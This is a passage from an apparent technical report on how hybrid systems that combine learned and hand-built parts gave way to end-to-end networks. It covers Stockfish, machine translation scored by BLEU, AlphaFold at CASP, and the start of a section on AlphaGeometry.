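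The hybrid stage was useful, even though removing the old evaluation eventually made little difference to playing strength. The old evaluation added about 20 Elo in August 2020 but only about 2 three years later, because better networks had made it mostly redundant.

### Stockfish in 2026

People were still designing the network's inputs in 2026. Stockfish 18, released that January, added threat inputs, each representing a pair of pieces on particular squares where one attacks or defends the other. *Stockfish TI is coming*, a forum thread by Hai, Modern Times and Pohl (2025), contains the developers' note on the change. The idea had already appeared in three other chess programs, and adapting it took Stockfish's contributors more than half a year and over 11,000 messages.

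Computing the threats slows the program down, but the wins and losses in the tests still correspond to a gain of about 2 Elo in the fastest games, 4 in slower ones and 7 in the slowest. These numbers are imprecise because the developers stopped each test once the result was clear enough. One commenter in the thread had expected the gain to shrink in slower games, because a longer search should find the threats by itself. Another, syzygy, suggested that the program needs enough time to make up for its lower speed, and that a more accurate evaluation may also make the search more efficient.

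Threat inputs serve the same purpose as KataGo's liberty and ladder inputs in Go, but the reason for them is stronger in chess because Stockfish's network has to be small. A larger network might not need them, but it would be slower. In September, Stockfish 19 replaced some redundant threat inputs with inputs for pairs of pawns.

Programmers have also kept improving the search by hand. Stockfish's developers say version 18 has a heavily refined search. One technique, called correction history, adjusts the network's scores using patterns that the program finds while it searches the current position. On the fastest computers, the program can examine more than 500 million positions a second.

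Chess completed the handover to learned evaluation in 2023, but the search around that evaluation is still full of hand-written chess knowledge. This hybrid may be a stable design rather than a transition. Stockfish has combined a learned evaluation with a hand-written search for six years and still regularly wins the main tournaments for chess programs, ahead of Leela, which has much less engineering. Stockfish's releases so far show no sign that a learned search is about to replace the hand-written one.

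The reason seems to be the time each calculation takes. In speech recognition, a larger network could do the work of the Markov model and the dictionary better, and it could take a fraction of a second to do so. A chess program gets exact information from every move it tries, and it can try millions in the time a large network needs for a few thousand. As long as people run chess programs on ordinary processors, a small network with a fast search is hard to beat. Cheaper chips for neural networks would weaken that advantage, and developers might then find that they no longer needed parts of the search, just as they no longer needed the old evaluation.

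## Machine translation: neural scores inside phrase-based systems

The hybrid stage was short in machine translation. Neural networks began to improve the leading systems greatly in 2014, and by the summer of 2016 purely neural systems had overtaken most of those hybrids. Speech recognisers kept their Markov models for years longer. In translation, removing the engineered parts also coincided with a large gain in quality, unlike in chess.

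### How phrase-based translation works

From about 2003, the standard method translated a sentence in phrases, meaning any short runs of words, whether or not they were grammatical units. A program matched up the words in millions of sentences and their translations, then collected the corresponding phrases in a phrase table with the probability of each translation. A language model of the kind used in speech recognition, trained on a much larger body of text in the target language, scored the wording. A reordering model estimated how likely each phrase was to change position, which matters for languages such as German that often put the verb at the end.

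The system adds up these judgements for each candidate translation e of a source sentence f:

score(e, f) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₙhₙ(e, f)

Most of the h terms are logarithms of probabilities, and each λ is a weight. A search builds translations piece by piece, keeps the most promising partial ones, and outputs the complete translation with the highest score. Developers tune the weights on a few thousand sentences with known translations.

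The formula is a weighted sum, like Stockfish's old evaluation, and any function that scores a candidate translation can be added as a term. To add a neural network, developers append λₙ₊₁ log p(e | f), where p is the network's probability, and tune the weights again, which leaves the new weight near zero if the network doesn't help.

In an invented example, the system has to translate the German *Bank* in a sentence about a man sitting in a park. The word can mean a bench or a financial bank.

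| Term | Weight | "bench" | "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase table | 1.0 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Language model | 0.5 | −9.0 | −8.8 |
| Reordering | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total without the network | | −6.3 | −5.3 |
| Neural network | 0.8 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Total with the network | | −7.1 | −7.7 |

The phrase table prefers "bank" because it is the commoner translation. The network takes the word for "park" into account and reverses the decision.

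### BLEU

The usual quality score is BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It measures how many of the output's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on. B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Researchers compute the shares over a whole test set and usually multiply the final score by 100.

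If the reference is "the committee met again on Monday" and the output is "the committee met again this Monday", five of six words match, as do three of five word pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word sequences. The BLEU score is about 54, although a reader would hardly mind the difference. BLEU therefore penalises legitimate alternatives, and extra reference translations raise it, so scores are comparable only on the same test set.

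### Neural scores in strong and weak systems

In *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014) added a neural network to a hierarchical translation system, which resembles a phrase-based system but allows gaps within phrases. The network predicted each target word from the previous three target words and eleven source words centred on the word being translated. The older system's word alignment identified that central word, so even the network's input depended on an engineered component.

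Speed was the main obstacle. A standard network had to score all 32,000 words in its vocabulary to calculate the probability of one, and it made 110 predictions a second. Devlin and colleagues trained the network so that its raw scores were already close to probabilities, and it no longer needed to score the other words. They also calculated in advance what each word contributes to the first layer in each position, much as Stockfish's network later reused stored sums. Together the two changes raised the speed to 1.4 million predictions a second and reduced the gain in BLEU only from 6.4 to 6.1 points in a test on Arabic web forums.

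They added the network and several variants of it to two versions of their system. The test set had four reference translations for each sentence.

| System | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Simple, with the networks | 49.7 | 32.2 |
| Strong | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Strong, with the networks | 52.8 | 34.7 |

For Arabic, the networks improved the simple system as much as all the extra features the team had refined over several years. The networks would have moved it from tenth place to first in a 2012 evaluation. They improved the strong system only half as much, presumably because they partly duplicated its features. Still, three points was a large gain for a system that already beat the winner of that evaluation and included another neural language model.

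The gain also depended on how the parts were joined. On the web forum test, the main network added 1.6 points to the strong system when it took part in the search, but only 0.3 when it just reranked a list of 1,000 finished candidates.

*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) used two neural networks to score every pair in a phrase table. The first condensed the source phrase into a list of numbers, and the second used that list to calculate the probability of the target phrase. The researchers added this score as one more term in the formula the system used to rank translations. The score depended only on the two phrases, not on the rest of the sentence, and adding it gained about half a BLEU point.

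### Whole sentences in one network

In the same year, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used a similar pair of networks to translate whole sentences in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, without a phrase table, alignment or reordering model. They also used the networks to rerank 1,000 candidates from the phrase-based system that Cho and colleagues had started from. These results, and later ones from Google, are for English-to-French translation on the 2014 test set of WMT, an annual competition in which research groups translate the same unseen texts.

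| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| With Cho and colleagues' phrase scores | 33.9 |
| With those scores and a neural language model | 34.6 |
| Sutskever and colleagues' five networks alone | 34.8 |
| The baseline's candidates, reranked by five networks | 36.5 |
| Best WMT entry of 2014 | 37.0 |
| Google's single network, 2016 | 39.0 |
| Google's eight networks combined, 2016 | 41.2 |

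In 2014 the hybrid scored 1.7 points higher than the networks alone. A single network without the phrase-based system scored 30.6, below the baseline. One handicap was that the network could not produce any word outside its fixed vocabulary of 80,000 French words.

Within two years, researchers had found ways around the main handicaps. With attention, the decoder no longer had to work from a single summary of a long sentence. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, 2016) describes two more techniques. The systems split rare words into common fragments, so a fixed vocabulary can cover nearly any word. They also gain extra training pairs by using an older or reverse system to translate target-language text back into the source language. This let the network train on the large collections of untranslated text that had been an advantage of the phrase-based language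 model. With these and other methods, the Edinburgh systems scored 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU higher than the team's own neural baselines.

### The change of lead in 2015 and 2016

Philipp Koehn, one of the inventors of phrase-based translation, writes in his 2017 textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation* that WMT had only one purely neural entry in 2015. That system was competitive, but statistical systems did better overall. In 2016 neural systems won for almost all language pairs, and by 2017 nearly every entry was neural.

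The margin was substantial. For English into German in 2016, Edinburgh's neural entry scored 34.2 BLEU, its system based on grammatical structure 30.6 and its phrase-based system 28.4. In a talk that July, *Neural Machine Translation: Breaking the Performance Plateau*, Sennrich compared several years of systems on a single older test set:

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
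| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

The 2015 neural system came from Montreal and the others from Edinburgh. The best score rose by 0.85 points a year from 2013 to 2015. At that rate, the next gain of 2.7 points would have taken about three years, but it took one, which put it a little over two years ahead of the trend, much like Stockfish's jump. However, the trend covers only two years, and it already includes some of the hybrid gain because the 2015 syntax-based system contained neural language models. The neural systems improved by almost six points in a year, which took them from clearly behind to clearly ahead between two competitions.

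In *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (2016), Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues examined what neural translation had improved. They used English talks that four systems, one of them purely neural, had translated into German for a 2015 evaluation, and professional translators corrected the output. The neural system's translations needed 26% less correction than those of the best competitor. They had 17% fewer errors in word choice, 19% fewer in word endings and 50% fewer in word order. Two of the three competing systems already used neural language models to rerank their output, so the purely neural system beat hybrids as well as older designs. Its advantage shrank on long sentences.

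At WMT in 2016, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Sennrich put attention-based networks into the search of a phrase-based system. Their hybrid beat the best purely neural entry for Russian into English by 1.1 BLEU. A hybrid with an up-to-date network could still win, but few groups pursued the idea for long.

Hybrids therefore led for about two years, counting from Devlin and colleagues' result. One could also count from earlier systems that used neural language models for reranking, but their gains were smaller.

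### Google's switch

Google moved even faster in translation than it had in speech. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight layers to encode the sentence and eight to generate the translation. In September 2016 the company began using it for all Chinese-to-English translations in its web and mobile apps. In November it extended the network to translation between English and eight languages, which accounted for more than 35% of Google Translate's queries.

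People fluent in both languages rated translations of sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese into English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the network 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the network closed 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. Across the six language directions tested, it closed between 58% and 87% of the gap. Google's researchers note that the sentences were isolated and simple, so the ratings don't show how close the network was to a human translator on a whole document.

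Users may have gained more than the research scores suggest. Devlin and colleagues point out that typical translation engines, especially fast ones covering many languages, scored much lower than their strong research system. Some of that system's features needed language-specific resources. A company replacing a simpler engine had more to gain from a network than a laboratory that had spent years on Arabic.

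### Little data and unfamiliar subjects

Neural systems did worse than phrase-based ones when they had little training data. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained both kinds on different amounts of English–Spanish text. With about 400,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. By the time the training text reached 24 million words, the neural system was ahead, at 25.7 against 24.7. With all 386 million words, it reached 31.1, while the phrase-based system got 28.4, or 30.4 with a larger language model.

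Neural systems also did poorly on unfamiliar subjects. A neural system trained on medical texts scored 3.9 on legal ones, compared with 10.2 for a phrase-based system. Both scores are poor, but the neural system's errors were more deceptive because its output was often fluent but unrelated to the source. It translated a German sentence meaning "look around you" as something like the title of an official document.

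Part of the data problem came from how the networks were set up. Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that a smaller, more carefully tuned network could match or beat phrase-based translation with only about 100,000 words of German–English text. Training on many languages at once helped further. But neural translation still depends on data. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, compares two generations of a translation model, both the same size, on 64 less common languages. Two language models scored the translations to and from Chinese. The older model, which was not designed to cover these languages, scored 64 out of 100. The newer one, which extended coverage to more than 100 languages, scored 92.

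*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best systems struggle with non-standard writing and specialised terms. Despite these weaknesses, developers did not return to phrase-based systems, because they found that giving networks more data helped more.

### Why the hybrid stage was short

One possible reason is that the phrase-based system limited what a network could contribute, as in the general argument about bottlenecks in hybrids. The search is a more likely bottleneck than the phrase table. To save time, it merges partial translations that end in the same few words, on the assumption that earlier words no longer matter. Devlin and colleagues' network fitted this scheme because it used only three previous words. A recurrent network does not fit because it uses every word written so far, so researchers mostly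 used such networks to rerank finished translations. The large drop in word-order errors that Bentivogli and colleagues found also suggests that the old search was a handicap, since it ordered words with little context.

Sutskever and colleagues calculated that a perfect choice from the phrase-based system's lists of 1,000 candidates would have scored about 45 BLEU, far above the 36.5 that their networks achieved. The lists therefore contained better translations than the ones the networks selected. The 45 figure overstates the room for improvement, because a perfect choice requires knowing the reference translation, but the gap makes it hard to argue that the phrase table had already set a firm limit on quality.

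Maintenance probably mattered at least as much for companies. A hybrid needs the old system's aligner, phrase tables, language model and tuning as well as the network, and most of this has to be rebuilt for each language pair. Google soon showed that one network could serve several pairs if a marker at the start of the input named the target language. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said in 2017 that about 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000. The 500 lines don't include TensorFlow, the general software library that performed most of the computation, but other projects shared the work of maintaining it. Networks saved engineers' time, but they took a lot of computing power to run and train. Google needed about six days on 96 graphics processors to train one English–French model.

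Translation also lacked the time pressure that favours hybrids in chess and live speech recognition. A translation service usually receives the whole sentence at once and can take a moment to translate it.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

General language models have since overtaken networks built only for translation. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best system overall, with wins in nine language pairs. In the 2025 task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, winning in 14 of the 15 pairs that people evaluated. Human reference translations were in the top group for only six of those pairs.

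General models also lead the automatic scores for the 2026 test set. *Hy-MT3* reports the highest score, 92.6 out of 100, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, followed by 91.3 for Qwen3.8-Max and 89.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol, all with extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was itself one of the two judges, and an earlier Qwen model was the other. With a different judge, Qwen3.8-Max came first by a negligible margin. Official rankings rely on human evaluation under the WMT (2026) rules and can differ a good deal from automatic ones. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human evaluators placed it well below the top systems.

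Some WMT entrants now build hand-designed procedures around language models. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have two commercial models each translate a text eight times, trying to improve on the previous attempt each time. One of the models then compares the candidates in pairs. It judges each pair in both orders because its preference can depend on which candidate comes first. A voting rule then picks the winner. This resembles the reranking of 2014, except that language models now produce the candidates as well as judge them.

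Older kinds of linguistic knowledge are now used mainly where there is little text to learn from. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a system that adds dictionary entries for translation into Belarusian and another that gives a language model explicit linguistic knowledge. It also lists a system for Northern Sámi and English from Apertium, a rule-based translation project. The developer built this system by combining existing dictionaries and adapting translation rules.

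## Protein structure prediction: from predicted distances to predicted structures

In protein structure prediction, as in machine translation, scores rose sharply when developers removed the engineered parts. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, a hybrid, had the best results on the hardest proteins in the field's main contest in 2018. Two years later, its successor replaced the hand-built folding procedure with a network that outputs the structure directly, and won by a much wider margin.

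### CASP and the GDT score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are linked. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, but measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports known structures for around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known sequences. Protein structure prediction is the task of calculating the shape from the sequence.

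The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, tests methods for predicting protein structures. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which assessors compare with the measured structures without knowing who made each prediction. For many proteins, a program can start from a template, the known structure of a related protein. The hardest category, free modelling, contains proteins with no detectable template.

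The main score is GDT_TS, usually shortened to GDT. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains how it works. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far one particular carbon atom in each residue is from its correct position. The score is the average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their correct positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If 40% are within 1 ångström, 65% within 2, 85% within 4 and 98% within 8, the GDT is 72.

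A random structure has a GDT score between 20 and 30, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Above about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many of the atomic details are too. A structure that scores near 90 is about as accurate as the experimental measurements, which contain errors and distortions from packing the protein into a crystal. In their overview of the 2020 contest, which has the same title, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) equate a GDT of 90 with an error of roughly 1.5 ångströms, about the width of a carbon atom.

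### The engineered pipeline

Before deep networks, the best programs for proteins without a template worked in three steps:

1. They searched databases for related sequences and lined them up, so that each column held the corresponding residue from every relative. This table is a multiple sequence alignment.
2. They looked for columns that changed together. If a mutation alters one residue, a second mutation in a residue touching it can restore the fit, so correlated changes suggest that two residues are close together in the folded protein.
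3. They assembled a structure from fragments and tried to minimise an energy function, a formula that gives lower values to more plausible shapes.

Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, describe the third step. The program repeatedly changes the shape of a short section of the chain, typically keeping changes that lower the energy. One run takes many thousands of moves, and the program needs many runs to explore enough shapes. Programmers designed the energy function and set its parameters using statistics from known structures. Predicted contacts were added as an extra term that favoured structures in which the predicted pairs of residues touched. A contact usually means that two particular carbon atoms, one in each residue, are within 8 ångströms of each other.

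The second step was unreliable for a long time because two residues that both touch a third may change together without touching each other. The CASP organisers measure precision, the share of each method's most confident contact predictions that are correct, and for many years it stayed at 20% or slightly more. Newer statistical methods could separate direct from indirect correlations by considering all pairs at once. The best precision reached 47% at CASP12 in 2016, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to these methods.

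### Networks that predicted contacts

Neural networks were already part of some contact predictors by then. Buchan and Jones (2017), in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, report a mean precision of 43% for their network-based server on 35 free-modelling domains, although they warn that the assessment may have flattered it. (A domain is a part of a protein that the assessors score separately.)

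*Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2017), from Jinbo Xu's group, used a deeper network that treated the contacts of a whole protein as one image. Earlier learned methods had predicted each pair of residues separately. Predicting all pairs together lets a network use the patterns that contacts form, much as an image network uses the pixels around an edge. The network still received hand-computed inputs, including the correlations from the second step, and a conventional program still used the predicted contacts to fold the chain.

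These networks had little effect on the structures submitted to CASP12 in 2016. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) reports that the best group did not use deep learning extensively, and that the leading contact network was not yet fully connected to a folding program. By CASP13 in 2018, several groups were using deep networks and the best contact precision had risen to 70%.

### The first AlphaFold

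DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Its network predicted distances instead of contacts, as Xu's group had started doing shortly before. For every pair of residues, the network gave a probability to each of 64 distance ranges. It also predicted the angles by which the chain twists at each residue. The network had 220 blocks of convolutional layers and took as input the sequence and features calculated from the alignment.

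A fixed rule then turned the probabilities into an energy function for that particular protein:

V_distance = −Σ [log P(d | sequence, alignment) − log P(d | length)]

The sum runs over all pairs of residues, and d is the distance between the two residues in the candidate structure. The second probability comes from a smaller network that is given the protein's length but not its sequence. Subtracting its logarithm removes the effect of distance patterns common to proteins in general.

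In an invented example, the main network gives a pair of residues a probability of 0.50 of being about 8 ångströms apart and 0.05 of being about 12 apart. The smaller network gives 0.10 for both distances. The pair then contributes −log(0.50 / 0.10) = −1.6 to the energy at 8 ångströms and −log(0.05 / 0.10) = +0.7 at 12. Moving the residues from 12 to 8 ångströms apart therefore lowers the energy by 2.3, provided the distances between other pairs don't change.

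DeepMind added a similar term for the angles and a term from Rosetta, an established modelling program, to stop atoms from overlapping. A standard optimiser, L-BFGS, then adjusted all the angles in the chain to reduce the total energy. It restarted many times from slightly altered structures, and AlphaFold kept the result with the lowest energy.

| Part of the first AlphaFold | Type |
|---|---|
| Search for related sequences, alignment and correlation features | Engineered |
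| Distance and angle predictions | Learned |
| Correction for protein length | Learned |
| Rule that converts probabilities into energy | Engineered |
| Term that prevents overlapping atoms | Engineered, from Rosetta |
| Optimiser | Engineered, general-purpose |
| Final adjustment and side chains | Engineered, from Rosetta |

The table omits fragment assembly because DeepMind dropped it. AlQuraishi reports that the team first tried more complex methods, including fragment assembly, and found halfway through the contest that simple optimisation was enough. It worked because the predicted distances gave a smooth energy function with a clear minimum.

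Senior and colleagues at DeepMind removed parts of AlphaFold to test how much each contributed, and found that the system depended heavily on the learned distances. They used the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the overall shape matches. The full system averaged about 0.64 on their test set, but only 0.27 without the distance term. Removing the angle term, the length correction or the Rosetta term made only a slight difference, and the final adjustment in Rosetta added just 0.007. Merging AlphaFold's 64 distance ranges reduced accuracy only when fewer than six remained.

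At CASP13, AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of the 43 domains that had no template or only a remote one, while the next best group did so on 14. AlphaFold's lead was unusually large for CASP, but other groups had also improved, and the Zhang group came first on proteins with templates.

### AlphaFold 2

The first AlphaFold's network was trained to predict distances, without regard to the structure that the optimiser later made from them. For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind built a new system whose network outputs the coordinates of the atoms, so training directly reduces the error in the final structure. In its contest slides, DeepMind (2020) summarised the change as "End-to-end folding instead of gradient descent".

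The network takes the alignment itself as input, whereas earlier systems used correlations calculated from it. It maintains two tables of numbers, one describing every residue in every related sequence and one describing every pair of residues in the target protein. A stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer updates both tables, relying mainly on attention, as the later translation networks did. Each table influences the other, so a better estimate of which residues are close helps the network interpret the alignment, and a better interpretation of the alignment improves that estimate.

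The Evoformer's design also reflects how distances between residues constrain one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair of residues using the entries that link both to a third. This makes consistency between entries easier to learn but does not guarantee it.

A second part, the structure module, treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. All residues start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them over several rounds. It can temporarily break the chain, which lets it correct one region without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an additional input.

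DeepMind also used the network to label more training data. A first version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team trained the final version from scratch on a mixture of measured structures and the most confident predictions. According to Jumper and colleagues, this improved accuracy considerably.

AlphaFold 2's median GDT was 92.4 over all domains and 87 in the free-modelling category. Its typical backbone error, leaving out the worst 5% of residues, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Other groups had a higher GDT on only four targets. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, so their shapes can depend on neighbouring proteins that were not in the network's input. The structures of the other two came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which may be less accurate than crystallography.

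### Engineered parts that remained

AlphaFold 2 is end-to-end from the alignment onwards, but several engineered parts remained:

- the database search that builds the alignment, which uses standard bioinformatics tools;
- a similar search for templates;
- the geometry built into the network, such as the triangle updates and the rigid bodies;
- a final relaxation with Amber, a set of equations for the forces between atoms.

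The sequence search was still essential. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences. Jumper and colleagues repeated the CASP14 predictions without two large databases that include sequences from environmental samples, removing them separately and then together. Removing one lowered the average GDT by 0.4 and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Each database could mostly replace the other, so testing them separately made both look nearly useless. Most of the loss came from a small number of proteins with few relatives in the remaining databases.

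By contrast, the final relaxation did not improve accuracy. It only corrected small violations of chemistry, such as bonds of the wrong length. The field had long expected physical models of atoms to be essential for atomic accuracy, and the CASP organisers had introduced a separate refinement category in 2008 for that reason. After CASP14, Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that this assumption seemed to be wrong.

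The built-in geometry is harder to assess. Jumper and colleagues found that many mechanisms contributed to accuracy. Networks with only one of the two kinds of triangle update still produced accurate structures, though networks with both did better. The team argues that such design helps the network learn efficiently from the limited number of known structures. The developers had moved much of their knowledge of proteins from the folding program into the layout of the network, whereas AlphaGo Zero's developers had mostly discarded their knowledge of Go.

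The team also used some manual procedures during the contest. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a protein of 2,180 residues that the assessors had divided into nine domains. Predicting each domain separately gave an average GDT of 67.4. The team then cut up the alignment of the full protein, predicted the domains from the pieces and fed some of the results back as artificial templates, which raised the average to 85.4. Training on longer stretches of chain later gave 86.5 without these steps.

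### The two jumps compared

Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, give median scores that put both steps on the same scale:

| Contest | Leading system | GDT, free modelling | GDT, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | Best conventional system | about 40 | |
| CASP13, 2018 | AlphaFold | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| CASP14, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87 | 92.4 |

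On the hardest proteins, the hybrid raised the score by about 19 points, and AlphaFold 2 raised it by another 28. The scale understates the second gain, because scores much above 90 mean little when the measurements are uncertain. If 90 is the practical limit, the gap to that limit fell from 50 points to 31 and then to 3.

AlQuraishi estimates that progress at CASP13 was roughly twice as fast as the average from CASP10 to CASP12, which implies an earlier rate of about 9.5 points per two-year contest. At that rate, the first AlphaFold's gain would have taken four years and AlphaFold 2's about six. Each gain came in two years, so the hybrid first AlphaFold was two years ahead of the trend and AlphaFold 2 was four years ahead. Compared with the faster pace at CASP13, AlphaFold 2 was only one year ahead. These figures are rough because AlQuraishi used averages instead of medians and the proteins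 change from one contest to the next.

At the same rate, the best score in 2018 might have been about 50 without the hybrid, and AlphaFold 2 would have gained 37 points in 2020 instead of 28. By this estimate, the hybrid made the later jump about a quarter smaller. The estimate assumes that AlphaFold 2 would have been ready by 2020 without its predecessor, which is doubtful because DeepMind built both systems and predicting distances remained one of the second network's training tasks.

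The hybrid AlphaFold was a sign of further progress, but a poor guide to how soon it would come. In 2019, AlQuraishi thought the average GDT might reach about 85 in around five years if the trend including AlphaFold continued. In the essay *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalls not expecting most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. Even after hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, AlQuraishi guessed a median of about 80.

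Other groups' systems kept improving at a more ordinary pace. By CASP14 they had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and automatic servers did about as well as the best entries of 2018. But on free-modelling targets, *Protein Structure Prediction* reports an average TM-score of 0.61 for the strongest of the other methods it compares, against 0.84 for AlphaFold 2. The larger gain in this field therefore came with the move from hybrid to end-to-end systems, whereas in speech recognition that move brought the smallest gain.

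One explanation is that the hybrid's design limited the network. Bouatta and colleagues note that separately predicted distances can contradict one another, so no real structure fits them all and an engineered procedure has to find a compromise. A network trained on the final structure can learn to avoid such contradictions. But the first AlphaFold's structures were generally accurate when its predicted distances were, so the optimiser was probably not its main limit. Better distances would have improved the hybrid too, and using the whole alignment, as AlphaFold 2 did, could have supplied them.

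End-to-end training alone was also not enough, since a few earlier networks that predicted coordinates directly were less accurate than the hand-crafted pipelines. AlphaFold 2 combined it with attention, the full alignment, built-in geometry and extra training data, so removing the optimiser cannot account for all of the 28-point gain. Other researchers could reproduce much of the gain once they knew the general approach. Within months, an academic team built the network described in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021), which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

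### AlphaFold 3 and simpler networks

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It has less built-in geometry because a diffusion model replaces the structure module and its rigid bodies. The diffusion model starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them towards a plausible structure in many small steps.

This brought only a modest improvement on single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that public servers running AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 had the same median GDT at CASP16 in 2024. AlphaFold 3 had a better average because it failed badly less often. Most predictions were already about as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows, so the median had little room to improve. AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat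 every participating group on small molecules binding to proteins.

*SimpleFold* (2025) removes more of the protein-specific design, replacing the table of residue pairs and the triangle updates with general-purpose transformer blocks. The network learns to move atoms from random positions to the correct ones, a training method called flow matching. An additional training term still measures the accuracy of distances within the protein. The largest version, with three billion weights, is competitive on standard tests, and the researchers report that accuracy improves as the model grows. AlphaFold 2's specialized design therefore seems to have been useful for reaching high accuracy in 2020, but not permanently necessary.

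Meanwhile, many CASP groups have been building new hybrids around AlphaFold. The best single-protein entry at CASP16, Yang-Server, focused mainly on improving alignments and slightly outperformed AlphaFold 3. *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* (Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes the top-ranked method for protein complexes, which combined several learned models with a larger sequence search, a scoring procedure and manual corrections based on published evidence. Another group did well on antibodies by using a traditional physics-based program to generate starting positions for AlphaFold. Antibodies are difficult because they and their targets have no shared evolutionary history from which to infer contacts.

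Learned systems have not yet overtaken traditional ones for RNA. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the best deep learning entries at CASP16 were no better than traditional methods, and that both did very poorly without a template. The most successful group combined the two approaches. The organisers think the main reason deep learning has not done better is that far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are available for training. Neural translation similarly lagged behind phrase-based systems when there was little text to learn from.

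## Olympiad geometry: a language model guiding a symbolic prover

The hybrid stage in olympiad geometry lasted about eighteen months. In January 2024, DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, which combined a small language model with a hand-written prover and solved nearly as many geometry problems as an average gold medallist. By July 2025, general language models were earning gold-medal scores on the whole olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Hand-written methods later matched AlphaGeometry's score, so it is unclear how much its language model contributed.

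The problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, drawn from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

### How a symbolic prover works

A symbolic prover starts from the facts given in a problem and applies rules of the form "if X, then Y". One rule might be that if two triangles have three pairs of equal sides, their corresponding angles are also equal. Each new fact can trigger further rules, so the prover continues until nothing new follows. If the facts then include the statement to be proved, the prover traces back the steps that led to it, and these form the proof.

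Such rules handle sums and differences badly, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, added algebra to the prover they built for AlphaGeometry. The program gives every line a direction s, measured as an angle from a fixed axis. "Angle ABC equals angle XYZ" then becomes

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ)

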